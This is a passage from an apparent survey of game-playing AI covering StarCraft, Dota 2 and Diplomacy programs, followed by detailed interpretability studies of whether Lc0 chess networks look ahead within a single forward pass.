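The best of the newer agents trained from replays was about as strong as the networks from which AlphaStar's self-play started, and 1,390 points below the final AlphaStar. The comparison is inexact because the newer agents played all three races with one network, while AlphaStar used a separate network for each race and its self-play used several orders of magnitude more computation. Still, collecting more replays alone would probably not close the gap, because training on a tenth of the games worked almost as well as training on all of them.

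Tree search added 153 points when used during play, but it failed as a source of training targets. When Mathieu and colleagues trained the policy to predict the search's choices, the policy collapsed onto a few actions whose values the network had overestimated. They think this happened because the search chose actions unlike those in the replays, and the value estimates for such actions were unreliable. In AlphaGo Zero, the program would play an overestimated move, lose, and lower its estimate, but a fixed set of replays can't provide that correction.

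### Dota 2 without human games

OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, without training on human games. In 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public. That figure includes 3,140 wins in games that people abandoned. Without those games, its win rate was 99.0 percent.

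OpenAI Five played 80 percent of its training games against its current version and 20 percent against older ones. Like AlphaStar, it used no tree search. It shows that a system trained through self-play on game outcomes can reach the highest level in a complex video game without first imitating people.

But its developers supplied human knowledge in other ways. They designed a reward that gave credit for things like collecting resources, as well as for winning, and Berner and colleagues say these extra signals were important. A designed reward lets a network learn from partial progress long before it can win, so it can partly replace the replays that AlphaStar learned from. Fixed scripts handled some decisions, such as the order in which to buy items. The program also supported only 17 of the game's 117 characters and had 8,000 to 80,000 actions available at a typical step, far fewer than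 in StarCraft.

### Diplomacy with two players

In the board game Diplomacy, players give simultaneous orders to armies and fleets on a map of Europe. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained without human games or a designed reward. In a two-player version, DORA averaged 87 percent over 26 games against top human players.

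Unlike AlphaStar, DORA could calculate the exact result of any set of orders and search one turn ahead. It also found new moves by taking promising sets of orders and randomly changing the orders of a few neighbouring units. This raised its rating by 96 points, compared with 29 for trying completely random orders. A large number of actions doesn't make human games necessary if a program can explore well enough.

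In both StarCraft II and two-player Diplomacy, one side's gain is the other's loss. Such games have an equilibrium strategy that, if the sides are balanced, will not lose on average to any opponent. Self-play can in principle find this strategy without human games, so human data is a shortcut. Actual programs fall short of this ideal. For example, a program trained specifically to beat DORA at two-player Diplomacy won 90.5 percent of the time. Human games can therefore still help by preparing a program for the strategies people are likely to use, and AlphaStar's training included them partly for this reason.

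### When human conventions are part of the game

The full game of Diplomacy has seven players, who must cooperate to make progress although only one can win outright. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they must infer each other's intentions from their moves. One player can support another's attack, but only if the supporting order matches the attack exactly. Suppose two allies can attack in the north or the south, and either attack will work if both choose it. A player that has learned to go south will fail among players that always go north, however well it calculates.

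Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA from scratch for this game too. They compared it with SearchBot, a program from *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) that learned from human games and searched one turn ahead. SearchBot had ranked in the top 2 percent of players on a popular Diplomacy website. In each test, one program played against six copies of another, so equally good programs would score 14.3 percent.

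| One player | Six opponents | Score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Self-play starting from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play starting from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA and SearchBot each scored below average among copies of the other, whereas a program that was simply stronger should have scored above average. The same happened with two DORA programs that differed only in their random starting point. Each program had apparently learned its own conventions. More self-play can't fix this, because many conventions work equally well and finding out which ones people use requires data about people.

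*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to keep self-play compatible with people. During training, players seek to maximize:

expected score − λ × KL(new policy, human policy)

This is the reverse KL penalty from the previous section, with λ in place of β, so a larger λ keeps a player closer to human habits. Suppose people attack north 80 percent of the time and south 20 percent, but attacking south is worth 0.02 more. The new policy attacks south 23 percent of the time if λ is 0.1, 65 percent if it is 0.01, and almost always if it is 0.0001.

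The resulting program, Diplodocus, assumes that players have different λ values, with some playing much like humans and others nearly optimally. It plans against this mixture but chooses most of its own moves with a λ of 0.0001. It therefore expects others to follow human conventions but does not copy all their mistakes.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested DORA, BRBot and two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament with 62 people. BRBot had trained to play as well as possible against an imitation of human players. Each program played 50 games, always with six people, and the ranking covers the 43 participants who played at least five games.

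| Program | Average score | Rank by Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

DORA scored close to average among people, but its unfamiliar conventions left it far below the programs trained with human data. Diplodocus's lead over BRBot is within the margin of error, but it clearly beat BRBot in a separate test among programs, by 28 or 29 percent to 18.

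In both Diplomacy and StarCraft, starting from human games was not enough without a penalty for departing from human play. A version of DORA that started from human games but had no such penalty drifted away from human play and scored only 15 percent in the test among programs. AlphaStar without its KL penalty gained little from self-play. AlphaStar needed the penalty to keep practising strategies that might later win, though a better exploration method might also have achieved this. Diplodocus needed human data for a different reason, to predict what its partners would do.

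## Does a chess network look ahead within a single forward pass?

A chess network that plays without search chooses its move in a single forward pass, one run through its layers that turns a position into move probabilities. As the first section explained, whether the network looks ahead during that pass can't be inferred from its playing strength, so Jenner and colleagues examined the internal computations of Lc0's policy network. They found that in difficult tactical puzzles, the network's choice depends heavily on information about the move it would play on its next turn. It is less clear whether the network works out that later move or recognises a familiar pattern that includes it.

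### Where the network keeps its information

They studied T82, an Lc0 network. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, although Ruoss and colleagues had described it as convolutional. Like Chessformer, it keeps a separate vector for each square and updates it in every layer. In T82, each vector has 768 numbers, called the square's activations. Each layer has 24 attention heads, and each head has a 64 × 64 table of attention weights that set how much information one square takes from another.

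As in Chessformer, a move's score depends only on the final vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Information about a later move elsewhere on the board can therefore affect the score only if attention carries it to one of those two squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store future moves on the squares involved in them, and their experiments test this.

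One puzzle illustrates all the experiments. In this study a "move" is one player's turn, which chess players call a half-move, so the third move is the player's own next move:

1. White's knight goes to g6 and checks the king on h8.
2. Black's only reply is to take the knight with the pawn on h7.
3. White's rook goes from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate along the file that the pawn has just left.

T82 receives only the starting position. A network that evaluated the first move by material alone would not select it, because it gives up a knight for nothing.

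### Choosing the puzzles

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has one winning first move and a principal variation, the best line of play for both sides, of at least three moves. Early results on such puzzles were noisy, probably because simple pattern matching solves many of them. They therefore brought in a much weaker Lc0 network, Little Demon 2, which has only 390,000 weights, and kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

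- Little Demon 2 gives none of the player's moves in the principal variation a probability above 10 percent.
- T82 gives each of those moves at least 50 percent.
- Little Demon 2 gives the opponent's reply at least 50 percent.

The first two conditions select positions where T82 does something the weak network can't. The third selects positions where the opponent's reply is obvious, so there is one definite third move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 percent of the original set, met all three conditions. The researchers chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not adjust them to improve the later results.

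This selection makes look-ahead more likely but doesn't guarantee it. T82 has about 280 times as many weights as Little Demon 2, so it can also store far more patterns, including rare and complicated ones.

The researchers studied only puzzles that T82 solved so that they would know which line to look for. When T82 fails a puzzle, it might be following any of many wrong lines, or it might have found the solution and overridden it.

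### Corrupting one square at a time

Activation patching measures how much a network's output depends on the information stored in one place. Here it has four steps:

1. Run the network on the original position and note the probability of the right move.
2. Run it on a corrupted position, which has one small change that makes the move wrong, and save every square's vector after every layer.
3. Run the original position again, but after a chosen layer replace one square's vector with the saved one.
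4. Let the remaining layers run, and see how far the probability of the right move falls.

If it falls a long way, the square held information at that layer that the network needed and that the corruption had changed.

Jenner and colleagues measured the fall in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to the right move. The same fall in log odds lowers p by fewer percentage points when the network starts out more confident.

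| Loss in log odds | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 37% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 67% |
| 1.88 | 13% | 58% |

If the original and corrupted positions differ in many ways, replacing almost any vector does damage, and the test can't single out any of them. So for each puzzle, a program tried a few hundred small changes, such as adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece. It kept those that cut T82's probability for the right move below 10 percent but lowered Little Demon 2's log odds by no more than 0.2. From these it picked the change that affected Little Demon 2's output least. In the knight puzzle, the change is on h6, between h4 and the black king. A piece there would block the rook's check, so the sacrifice would just lose a knight.

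In the early layers, replacing the vector for h6 does the most damage, because h6 is the only square where the two inputs differ. In the late layers, g6 matters most, because the network computes the knight move's score partly from that square. In the middle layers, the most important square is h4, where the rook will land two moves later.

The same pattern holds on average across the puzzles. In layer 10, corrupting the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88, more than three times the comparison figure of 0.55. The comparison is demanding because it takes the largest effect in each puzzle from any square other than the corrupted one and the two target squares, then averages those effects across puzzles.

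The opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply was usually obvious, or that hiding the best reply from the network doesn't make the first move look worse. The square the piece leaves on the third move, d4 in the example, also had little effect, and they don't know why.

### Cutting the connections between squares

If information about the rook's move is stored at h4 and affects the score of the knight's move, some attention head probably carries it to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the network's 360 heads one at a time to find such a head. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect.

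One of the attention head's 4,096 weights sets how much information the first move's target square draws from the third move's target square (in the example, how much g6 draws from h4). This weight was the largest of the 4,096 in 29.8 percent of the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* reports an ablation test on an attention head in layer 12 that seems to move information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting the single attention weight between those squares to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in more than 10 percent of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The head's location also fits the patching results from one puzzle, where h4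 (the third move's target) matters most in layers 10 and 11 and g6 (the first move's target) matters most after layer 12. But in most puzzles the drop was below 1.5, so the network probably has other routes for this information.

A second ablation tested whether the network computes what the third move would achieve. Some attention heads have weights that closely follow how a piece moves. In a "knight head", for example, each square attends mainly to squares a knight's move away. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads by inspecting random positions. They left out pawns, queens and kings, for which they found only weaker signs of such heads.

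If T82 uses these heads to find the effects of a rook on h4, blocking them should make its choice of first move worse. The ablation stops every square except d4 from receiving information from h4 through the rook heads. This keeps the connection for the rook's move and removes only the connections for its consequences, such as the check on h8.

Jenner and colleagues ran this test on puzzles whose principal variation continues past the third move, so that there were further consequences to work out. This excludes the knight puzzle, which ends in mate on the third move. The log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles. Blocking heads for the other piece types, or information from a random square, hardly changed the network's output.

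The ablations of other piece types and random squares are the useful comparison for the 60 percent figure. They show that the damage depends on blocking the right kind of head at the right square. The figure does not make the rook heads more important than L12H12, because blocking them removes 63 weights in each of 29 heads, about 1,800 in total, whereas the earlier test removed one.

T82's value output, which estimates the chance of winning, depends on the same mechanisms. Jenner and colleagues repeated the experiments on this output and got similar results, which is expected because the value and policy outputs share all 15 layers.

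### Reading the third move from the activations

Patching and ablation show that the network depends on information from h4, but they don't show what that information is. A probe, like the one Karvonen used to classify players' skill, can test whether a specific fact is readable from the activations. If a simple probe succeeds, the activations probably contain that fact in an accessible form.

The probe takes the vector of the first move's target square and compares it with the vector of each square y on the board:

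score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_g6)

Here h_y is the vector for square y, h_g6 is the vector for g6, and U and V are learned tables that reduce each vector from 768 numbers to 32. The probe predicts the square with the highest score, which should be h4 in the knight puzzle. Jenner and colleagues call the probe bilinear because the score is linear in each of the two vectors. They copied its form from the way L12H12 computes attention weights. A second probe of the same kind starts from h4 and predicts the square the piece comes from, which is d4.

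Jenner and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 70 percent of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy in predicting the third move's target square rose through most of the network and peaked at 92 percent after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15 percent on a copy of T82 with random weights. That is still well above the 1.6 percent expected from guessing among 64 squares, perhaps because a random network passes on some information about where the pieces stand.

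The baseline shows that the probe doesn't solve the puzzles by itself, but not that T82 represents the third move as a move. A trained network also computes useful facts about the present position, such as which squares are attacked and which kings are exposed, and the third move might be predictable from those facts. Erik Jenner, the study's lead author, said in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024) that if he had only the probe, he would worry about any claim about the network's mechanism. He considers the patching and ablation experiments more robust, but says they need more interpretation before they count as evidence of look-ahead.

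Sandmann and colleagues later repeated the analyses on the same network. The same selection criteria gave them 23,601 solved puzzles, and their probe reached 90 percent. This is good evidence that the measurements are reproducible, but they built on the original code, so the repetition would not necessarily expose a mistake in the method.

### Could the network be recognising a pattern?

A commenter on a forum post about the study by Jenner and colleagues argued that T82 may only recognise patterns that span several moves. Using the knight puzzle as his example, he said a network could learn that a knight move to g6 is often strong when the king is on h8, a queen or bishop controls g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it would also learn when the sacrifice fails, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 or a black knight on g2 guards h4.

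A network that has stored many detailed patterns and never steps through the moves could produce all three results. It would still need information about h4, so corrupting that square would make it less likely to play the sacrifice. Attention would have to carry that information to g6, so cutting that connection would also impair the network. A probe might learn to read h4 from the pattern.

The experiments rule out some simpler explanations. Information from a square that matters only later changes T82's choice, so it can't be choosing these moves only by what the first move looks like. Similar or larger changes elsewhere had much less effect, so the ablations don't merely show that a damaged network plays worse. T82 also uses the information on the third move's target square, rather than just producing it as a by-product.

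The patching results don't show what the important information on h4 is. It could be that a rook there will give mate once the pawn has captured, which is a fact about a future position, or only that nothing currently stands between h4 and h7, which a stored pattern could require. Patching can't distinguish these possibilities because it replaces the square's entire vector. The piece-movement ablation has a similar limit, since the same heads probably also track which squares the pieces attack now.

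The probe could have connected the two kinds of evidence if using it to remove only the representation of the third move had stopped the network from playing the first move. That would have shown that the representation affects the choice. Jenner told Filan that subtracting what the probe had found often harmed T82's play, but that random changes to the activations did similar harm. The team also had no result in which inserting a different future move led the network to choose a different first move.

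Jenner replied to the reader that pattern recognition and look-ahead lie on a spectrum. At one end, a network learns the sacrifice only for these exact squares. A slightly more general network also handles the mirror image, with the king on a8. A still more general one learns that the h7 pawn is effectively pinned, because capturing on g6 exposes the king, and can use this when another piece lands on g6. Further steps like these eventually lead to a general algorithm. He placed T82 somewhere in the middle, mainly because the same attention heads seem to serve a wide range of positions.

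The reader accepted that a pattern-recognising network could reuse general components, such as one that finds the squares a bishop can reach. His test of look-ahead is whether the network can combine these components in a way that never came up in training. If no training game had contained a bishop blocking this particular mate, a network that follows the moves would still find the block, while one that relies on stored patterns would wrongly recommend the sacrifice.

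He proposed training a network both to choose moves and to detect whether a position contains a forced mate. For one tactical motif, the training data would leave out the examples that teach the network to recognise the mate but keep those that teach it the moves. A network that looks ahead should still recognise the mate by following moves it has learned to find. Jenner expected that for a narrow motif the network would succeed even without looking ahead, if the two outputs shared most of their layers. In that case, success would not settle the dispute, although failure would count against look-ahead.

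The strength of the case depends on what counts as look-ahead. If a network only has to represent a later move and use it to choose the present one, the three lines of evidence together make a good case, though no single experiment shows both the representation and its use. They provide much less support for a general procedure that plays through a line and evaluates the position at the end. Jenner and colleagues called their findings an "existence proof" of learned look-ahead in the first version of the paper, then used the slightly more cautious "clear evidence" in the conference version.

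### Where the evidence applies

The results are strongest for sacrifices. In 83 percent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 percent before selection, the first two moves land on the same square, as they do on g6, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. In the other 17 percent of selected puzzles, most effects were similar in kind but weaker. For L12H12 the result reversed, and removing the one weight did less damage than removing the other 4,095. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, likewise found that this head matters most in puzzles of the knight-sacrifice type.

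Even some of the selected puzzles showed no effect. Jenner said that his team could usually explain such cases when they looked at them, but that readers might reasonably remain unconvinced. He guessed that the network always does some look-ahead, which makes no difference when simpler heuristics already give the answer.

The study also follows only one line of play in each puzzle, so it doesn't test whether the network searches internally by comparing several lines. The experiments don't show which algorithm T82 uses either. It might start from a promising mate and look for a move that prepares it, or it might consider possible first moves and evaluate each by its best continuation.

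These results also give little indication of how much of T82's strength comes from look-ahead. Jenner reported that the mechanisms seemed much less common in randomly chosen positions, though he had not measured this systematically. He added that much of the network's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions, which add up over a game.

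## How deep is this look-ahead, and does it decide the move?

Jenner and colleagues examined a single line and its third move. Three later studies investigated how far ahead Lc0's networks look, whether they follow more than one line, and whether this look-ahead determines the move they play. The evidence for look-ahead is fairly good at the fifth move and weak at the seventh. In thousands of puzzles, the network contains information about the winning line but plays a different move.

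### Five and seven moves ahead

Cruz used patching, ablation and probes on the same network, T82. He reused the original set of about 22,000 puzzles for lines of three and five moves, and collected about 2,200 more for lines of seven moves, which end with the player's fourth move.

He sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In a 112 puzzle, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, capturing the piece, and the third move lands on a different square. The knight sacrifice on g6 in the previous section is an example.

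The fifth move's importance depends heavily on this pattern. In 11223 puzzles, where the opponent's first two moves each capture the piece the player has just moved, corrupting the fifth move's target square greatly reduced the odds of the right first move. It had almost no effect in 11233 puzzles, where the fifth move captures the piece the opponent has just moved. Likewise, corrupting the third move's target square had a large effect in 112 puzzles and a small one in 122 puzzles.

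The attention head L12H12 carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. In some of these patterns, it also carries information there from the fifth move's target square. The network therefore seems to reuse one mechanism at different depths instead of storing a separate rule for each. There are exceptions, such as puzzles with the 12334 pattern, where the head draws on the third move although Cruz expected it to draw on the fifth.

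For the seventh move, patching had a small effect in most sets. A probe could predict the move's target square only slightly better from T82 than from a network with random weights. Cruz concludes that seven moves is near the network's limit. His puzzle selection may have weakened this result, because he required T82 to give at least 50 percent probability only to the first three moves of each line. T82 may not have found the later moves in some puzzles.

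As in the original study, patching a square that only the opponent moves to had little direct effect on the network's choice. But probes could decode the opponent's moves from the activations with high accuracy.

### Two lines at once

To test whether T82 follows alternative lines, Cruz looked for puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 percent and predicted with confidence how both lines continued. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, and the solution could not end in mate. Out of about four million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified.

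When the network had no clear preference between lines A and B, corrupting the target square of B's third move often made it more likely to play A's first move, and vice versa. This suggests that information about both continuations affects the choice. L12H12 appeared to carry information within each line but little between them.

These results are tentative. The effects were small, and the four puzzle groups Cruz reports contained only 36 to 111 puzzles each. The probabilities of all moves also sum to one, so anything that lowers the score of B's first move makes A's more likely. The network could therefore be scoring each move without comparing the lines that follow.

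Cruz acknowledges that he cannot tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A general pattern detector could also respond to the same arrangement of squares at several depths.

### Breaking BT4 into features

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes a way to find out what information the squares' vectors hold in BT4, the stronger Lc0 network. Each number in a vector usually takes part in representing many things at once, so Lin and colleagues trained simplified copies of the network's components that represent information as separate "features". The method has three steps:

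1. Train one copy of each attention component and one of each feed-forward component, which processes each square separately. Each copy has 16,384 features but may use only 30 at a time on any square, which encourages each feature to stand for one recognisable thing, such as an enemy knight.
2. For a given position and move, remove each active feature's contribution from BT4 and measure how much the move's probability changes. Keep the features with the largest effects.
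3. Remove each of these features again and measure how the later ones change. The result is a network of causes leading from the board to the move.

Because the interventions take place in BT4 itself, they measure effects on the real network. But in the worst cases, the copies account for only a little over 60 percent of the variation in a component's output, so the traced network can miss part of the computation.

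In one position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8 percent and prefers a pawn capture at 35.8 percent. The mate works because White's bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7 and Black's rook does not defend that square. BT4 represents both facts. When the researchers copied the feature that marks rook-defended squares onto h7, the mate's probability fell to 9.3 percent.

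White's own pawn on g2 has nothing to do with the mate, yet removing it raised the mate's probability to 91.7 percent. Deleting the feature that detects the pawn had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues attribute this to excessive concern with defense, because the pawn makes White's queen seem protected, which favors a cautious move. However, strongly suppressing the feature they associate with the queen's protection raised the mate's probability by only 3.6 percentage points. The pawn's influence is well established, but their explanation accounts for only a small part of it.

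Another example has the same knight sacrifice on g6 and rook mate on h4 as the previous section's puzzle. Features for the rook's attack are active on h4, and an attention feature in the last layer carries this information to g6. This evidence from a second network supports the earlier account of look-ahead and adds detail about what the squares represent. But the researchers chose this example and interpreted its features by hand.

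### How candidate moves compete

Across many positions, Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 most influential features for each of BT4's two most probable moves. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one.

| Positions | Overlap |
|---|---|
| All | 7.1% |
| One move clearly preferred | 1.6% |
| Two moves nearly tied | 8.4% |
| Both moves by the same piece | 13.7% |
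| Randomly chosen features | 0.2% |

An overlap of 7.1 percent means that the two moves, with 100 features each, have about 13 in common. Each feature also mainly affects others in its own set. In positions with a clear favorite, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by an average of 67.1 percent, and those for the other move by 1.8 percent.

BT4 therefore seems to build up support for its candidate moves largely in parallel. In deeper layers, the influential features become concentrated on the piece's starting and landing squares, which determine the move's score. The network then converts the scores to probabilities, so a higher score for one move lowers the probability of the others. There is little sign that the network compares lines before this step, although it could do so in the part of the computation that the copies miss.

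### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues returned to T82 and asked which move it would play if it stopped at each layer. Their method, the logit lens, feeds the activations from a middle layer into the network's normal policy output. T82 needs an adjustment because every component rescales the vectors after adding its result. Leaving aside a fixed scaling factor, each step is:

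new vector = normalise(old vector + component's output)

To read a move after layer 8, for example, the method sets the output of every later component to zero but keeps the normalising steps, so that the policy output receives vectors on roughly the same scale as in training.

The researchers treated the policy at each layer (numbered 0 to 14) as a separate player and held a tournament in which every player chose its most probable move.

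| Move read after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2268 |

The network's strength grows by 642 points up to layer 5, by only 89 over the next five layers and by 1,186 over the last four, including 598 from the final layer. The jump at layer 12 coincides with L12H12, which fits the idea that look-ahead makes the network stronger, but many other components operate in the same layers.

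Despite their low ratings, the middle layers may compute information that only later layers turn into a move. Training never required their vectors to work with the policy output. A middle layer's ranking of the moves has almost no correlation with the final ranking.

### The forgotten puzzles

In some puzzles, a middle layer ranks the solution first, but the network's final output favors another move. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". They found 8,648 by applying the original look-ahead study's selection rules to puzzles of this kind. They also required T82 to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 percent once the earlier moves had been played.

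The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of these puzzles, and the network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3 percent. Nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate. About 2,000 are mates in two, where seeing the player's next move would be enough.

The signs of look-ahead also appear in puzzles the network fails to solve. The third move's target square still has an unusually large effect in the middle and later layers. In 61.6 percent of these puzzles, cutting attention head L12H12's connection from that square to the first move's target square does more damage than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe predicts the third move's target square with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for puzzles the network solves.

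Sandmann and colleagues conclude that T82 computes the solution and then overrides it. A simpler explanation is that a middle layer picks the solution by chance. In the forgotten puzzles, 76.9 percent of the right moves are checks and 77.9 percent are captures. A layer that generally favors checks and captures would find many solutions without looking ahead, and having so many layers makes it more likely that at least one picks the right move.

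In 63.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the right move is still ranked first after the last attention component, and only the final feed-forward component displaces it. By then, the network has had nearly all its layers to work out the position. Among puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and the right move was ranked first after the second-to-last layer, cutting the L12H12 connection removed the move from first place in 29.9 percent. Look-ahead apparently supplied the solution in those cases. In the rest, the network may have used other routes or reached the move by a simpler rule.

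In 97.0 percent of forgotten puzzles, T82's value output rates the position after the right move above the position after the move T82 chose. These ratings come from running the network again on each position, one move further into the line. They show that T82 can identify the better move after it is played out, but not that it had already done so during the pass that chose the move.

Miłosz and colleagues report a contrasting result for BT4. In the positions that BT4 got wrong but self-play later corrected, its value output rated the game about even before the move, with a median difference of 0.02 between its chances of winning and losing. These positions weren't selected as forgotten puzzles, but they suggest that a network can keep the winning move among its candidates without evaluating that move as winning.

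### Do preferences for safe play cause the override?

Since T82 often replaces sacrifices with quiet moves, Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers favor safety too strongly. They measured this with terms from an old version of Stockfish that score things like king safety and threats. A layer's preference for a concept is the average change it would produce by playing according to its own probabilities:

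preference = Σ p(m) × (score after move m − score before it)

Suppose a quiet move improves king safety by 20 centipawns and an attack worsens it by 10. A layer that gives these moves probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 has a preference of −1, while a layer that gives them 0.8 and 0.2 has a preference of +14. In T82, the early and middle layers favor threats against the opponent, and the late layers increasingly favor protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

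A shift in preferences could accompany the override without causing it, so the researchers tested this by changing T82's activations. They used ordinary positions, not puzzles, to calculate the direction in the activations that made T82 give more weight to the opponent's threats. They pushed the activations after layer 13 in the opposite direction, by half the length of a typical activation vector. This recovered 71.7 percent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Pushes in random directions recovered far fewer.

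On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, T82 with the same push solved 519 that it had missed before and failed 129 that it had solved. It recovered 62.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles, but also solved 34.4 percent of those that no layer had solved. These figures and T82's original accuracy of 88.6 percent imply that nearly half of the 519 new solutions were to puzzles that no layer had solved.

That weakens the causal claim. Puzzles often reward sacrifices and attacks, so making a network play more aggressively should improve its score whether or not its last layer had overridden a correct move. The higher recovery rate for forgotten puzzles fits the override account, but the network may already have been closer to solving them. A fairer test would compare forgotten and never-solved puzzles for which the final network gave the correct move the same probability.

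The experiment shows that making T82 less sensitive to threats can restore the solution, but not that this sensitivity displaced the solution in the first place. Sandmann and colleagues call safe-play preferences a primary cause but acknowledge that they have not found how the network implements them. They found forgotten puzzles in several Lc0 networks but ran the causal tests only on T82. They also do not report whether the steered network plays better chess, which matters because Miłosz and colleagues made BT4 much better at puzzles but much worse at whole games.

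### Is the training target at fault?

T82 learned to predict a search's visit counts, so it might have learned to reject these moves because the search rejected them. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the original training search on each forgotten puzzle. On average, the search gave 93.1 percent of its visits to the right move, and that move received the most visits in 99.4 percent of puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed T82 toward the right move.

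The second-to-last layer had a lower training loss than the final layer in 77.5 percent of the puzzles. This comparison favors the earlier layer because the researchers selected puzzles that the final layer gets wrong. On solved puzzles, an engine finds the right move with less search when it uses the final layer's policy.

The experiment largely rules out the search's targets as the source of the fault, but not the choice of training positions. The researchers think the positions in the experiment most likely never occurred in training. Training reduces the average error over the training positions, and a preference for safe moves may lower that average even if it fails in rare tactical positions. The fault would then lie in how T82 generalises from ordinary games. Including more sacrifices among the training positions might reduce the fault without changing the targets.

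### How far ahead does BT4 find mate?

Forced mates provide a behavioural measure of how far ahead a network can look. Miłosz and colleagues tested BT4 on 20,000 positions at each depth from mate in one to mate in four, and on 4,465 mates in exactly five. On each turn, the network ran a new forward pass and had to choose a move that kept the forced mate.

A mate in five becomes a mate in four after the first correct move. If that position is as hard as the test set's mates in four, dividing the success rate on mates in five by the success rate on mates in four gives a rough accuracy for the first move alone.

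| Mate in | Solved completely | Implied accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

Lin and colleagues report 70.7 percent accuracy on mate in five with the same network, but they used a different sample and do not state their scoring rule. Accuracy falls with depth in both tests, though the exact figure depends on the test.

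A mate in five lasts nine moves by Cruz's count, and his evidence was already weak at the seventh. BT4 is stronger than T82 and may see further, but it can also choose the right first move because the attack looks promising, without representing the final mate. These accuracies put an upper limit on how reliably BT4 finds long combinations, but they don't measure how far ahead it looks internally.

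### Is "search" the right word?

Look-ahead counts as internal search only if the network also compares several lines of play. Cruz's results are modest evidence that T82 follows two lines in some positions. The evidence that networks compare lines is weaker, since Lin and colleagues found that the features behind rival moves in BT4 hardly affect each other. If a network scored two moves separately and compared them only at the output, that would be a very limited kind of search.

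MCTS uses the results from one line to decide where to look next, and it lowers its estimate of a move when it finds a strong reply. None of these researchers has shown a network doing either within a forward pass. The causal evidence is also weakest for the opponent's replies, which any search has to consider.

The errors also look different from those of an ordinary search. A program that examined every line to a fixed depth would find all the mates within that depth and become much less reliable beyond it. BT4 solves many mates in five but misses some mates in two, and in one position it preferred a pawn capture to mate in one. "Look-ahead" describes the findings better than "search" because information about later moves affects the choice in some tactical positions, but other preferences can outweigh it.

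An experiment that changed only the network's representation of the opponent's reply could strengthen the case for search. If the network then represented a different third move, and lowered its score for the first move when the new reply refuted that move, its computation would be much closer to working through a line of play.

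## Does the training method determine whether a network learns to plan?

Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in T82, a network that the Lc0 project trained by supervised learning on games an earlier model had played using search. The best-studied case of look-ahead in chess therefore comes from a network trained to predict, so networks can learn to plan without playing themselves.

Researchers have also found future moves represented in a network trained only by reward, and similar lookahead in one trained on solved puzzles. No single training method seems necessary for learning to plan. Researchers don't yet know whether the method affects how far ahead a network looks, because these networks also differ in architecture, task and strength.

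### What T82 learned from

As Sandmann and colleagues describe, T82 learned to predict a search's visit counts and the results of games. In the knight-sacrifice puzzle, a search would follow the line to the rook's checkmate and give most of its visits to the knight move. A network trained this way must predict those visits from the starting position alone. The loss has no term for the rook, but a network that takes the rook's next move into account will make better predictions. Supervised prediction can therefore reward look-ahead when a search has produced the labels. Jenner and colleagues note that AlphaZero's training has a similar objective.

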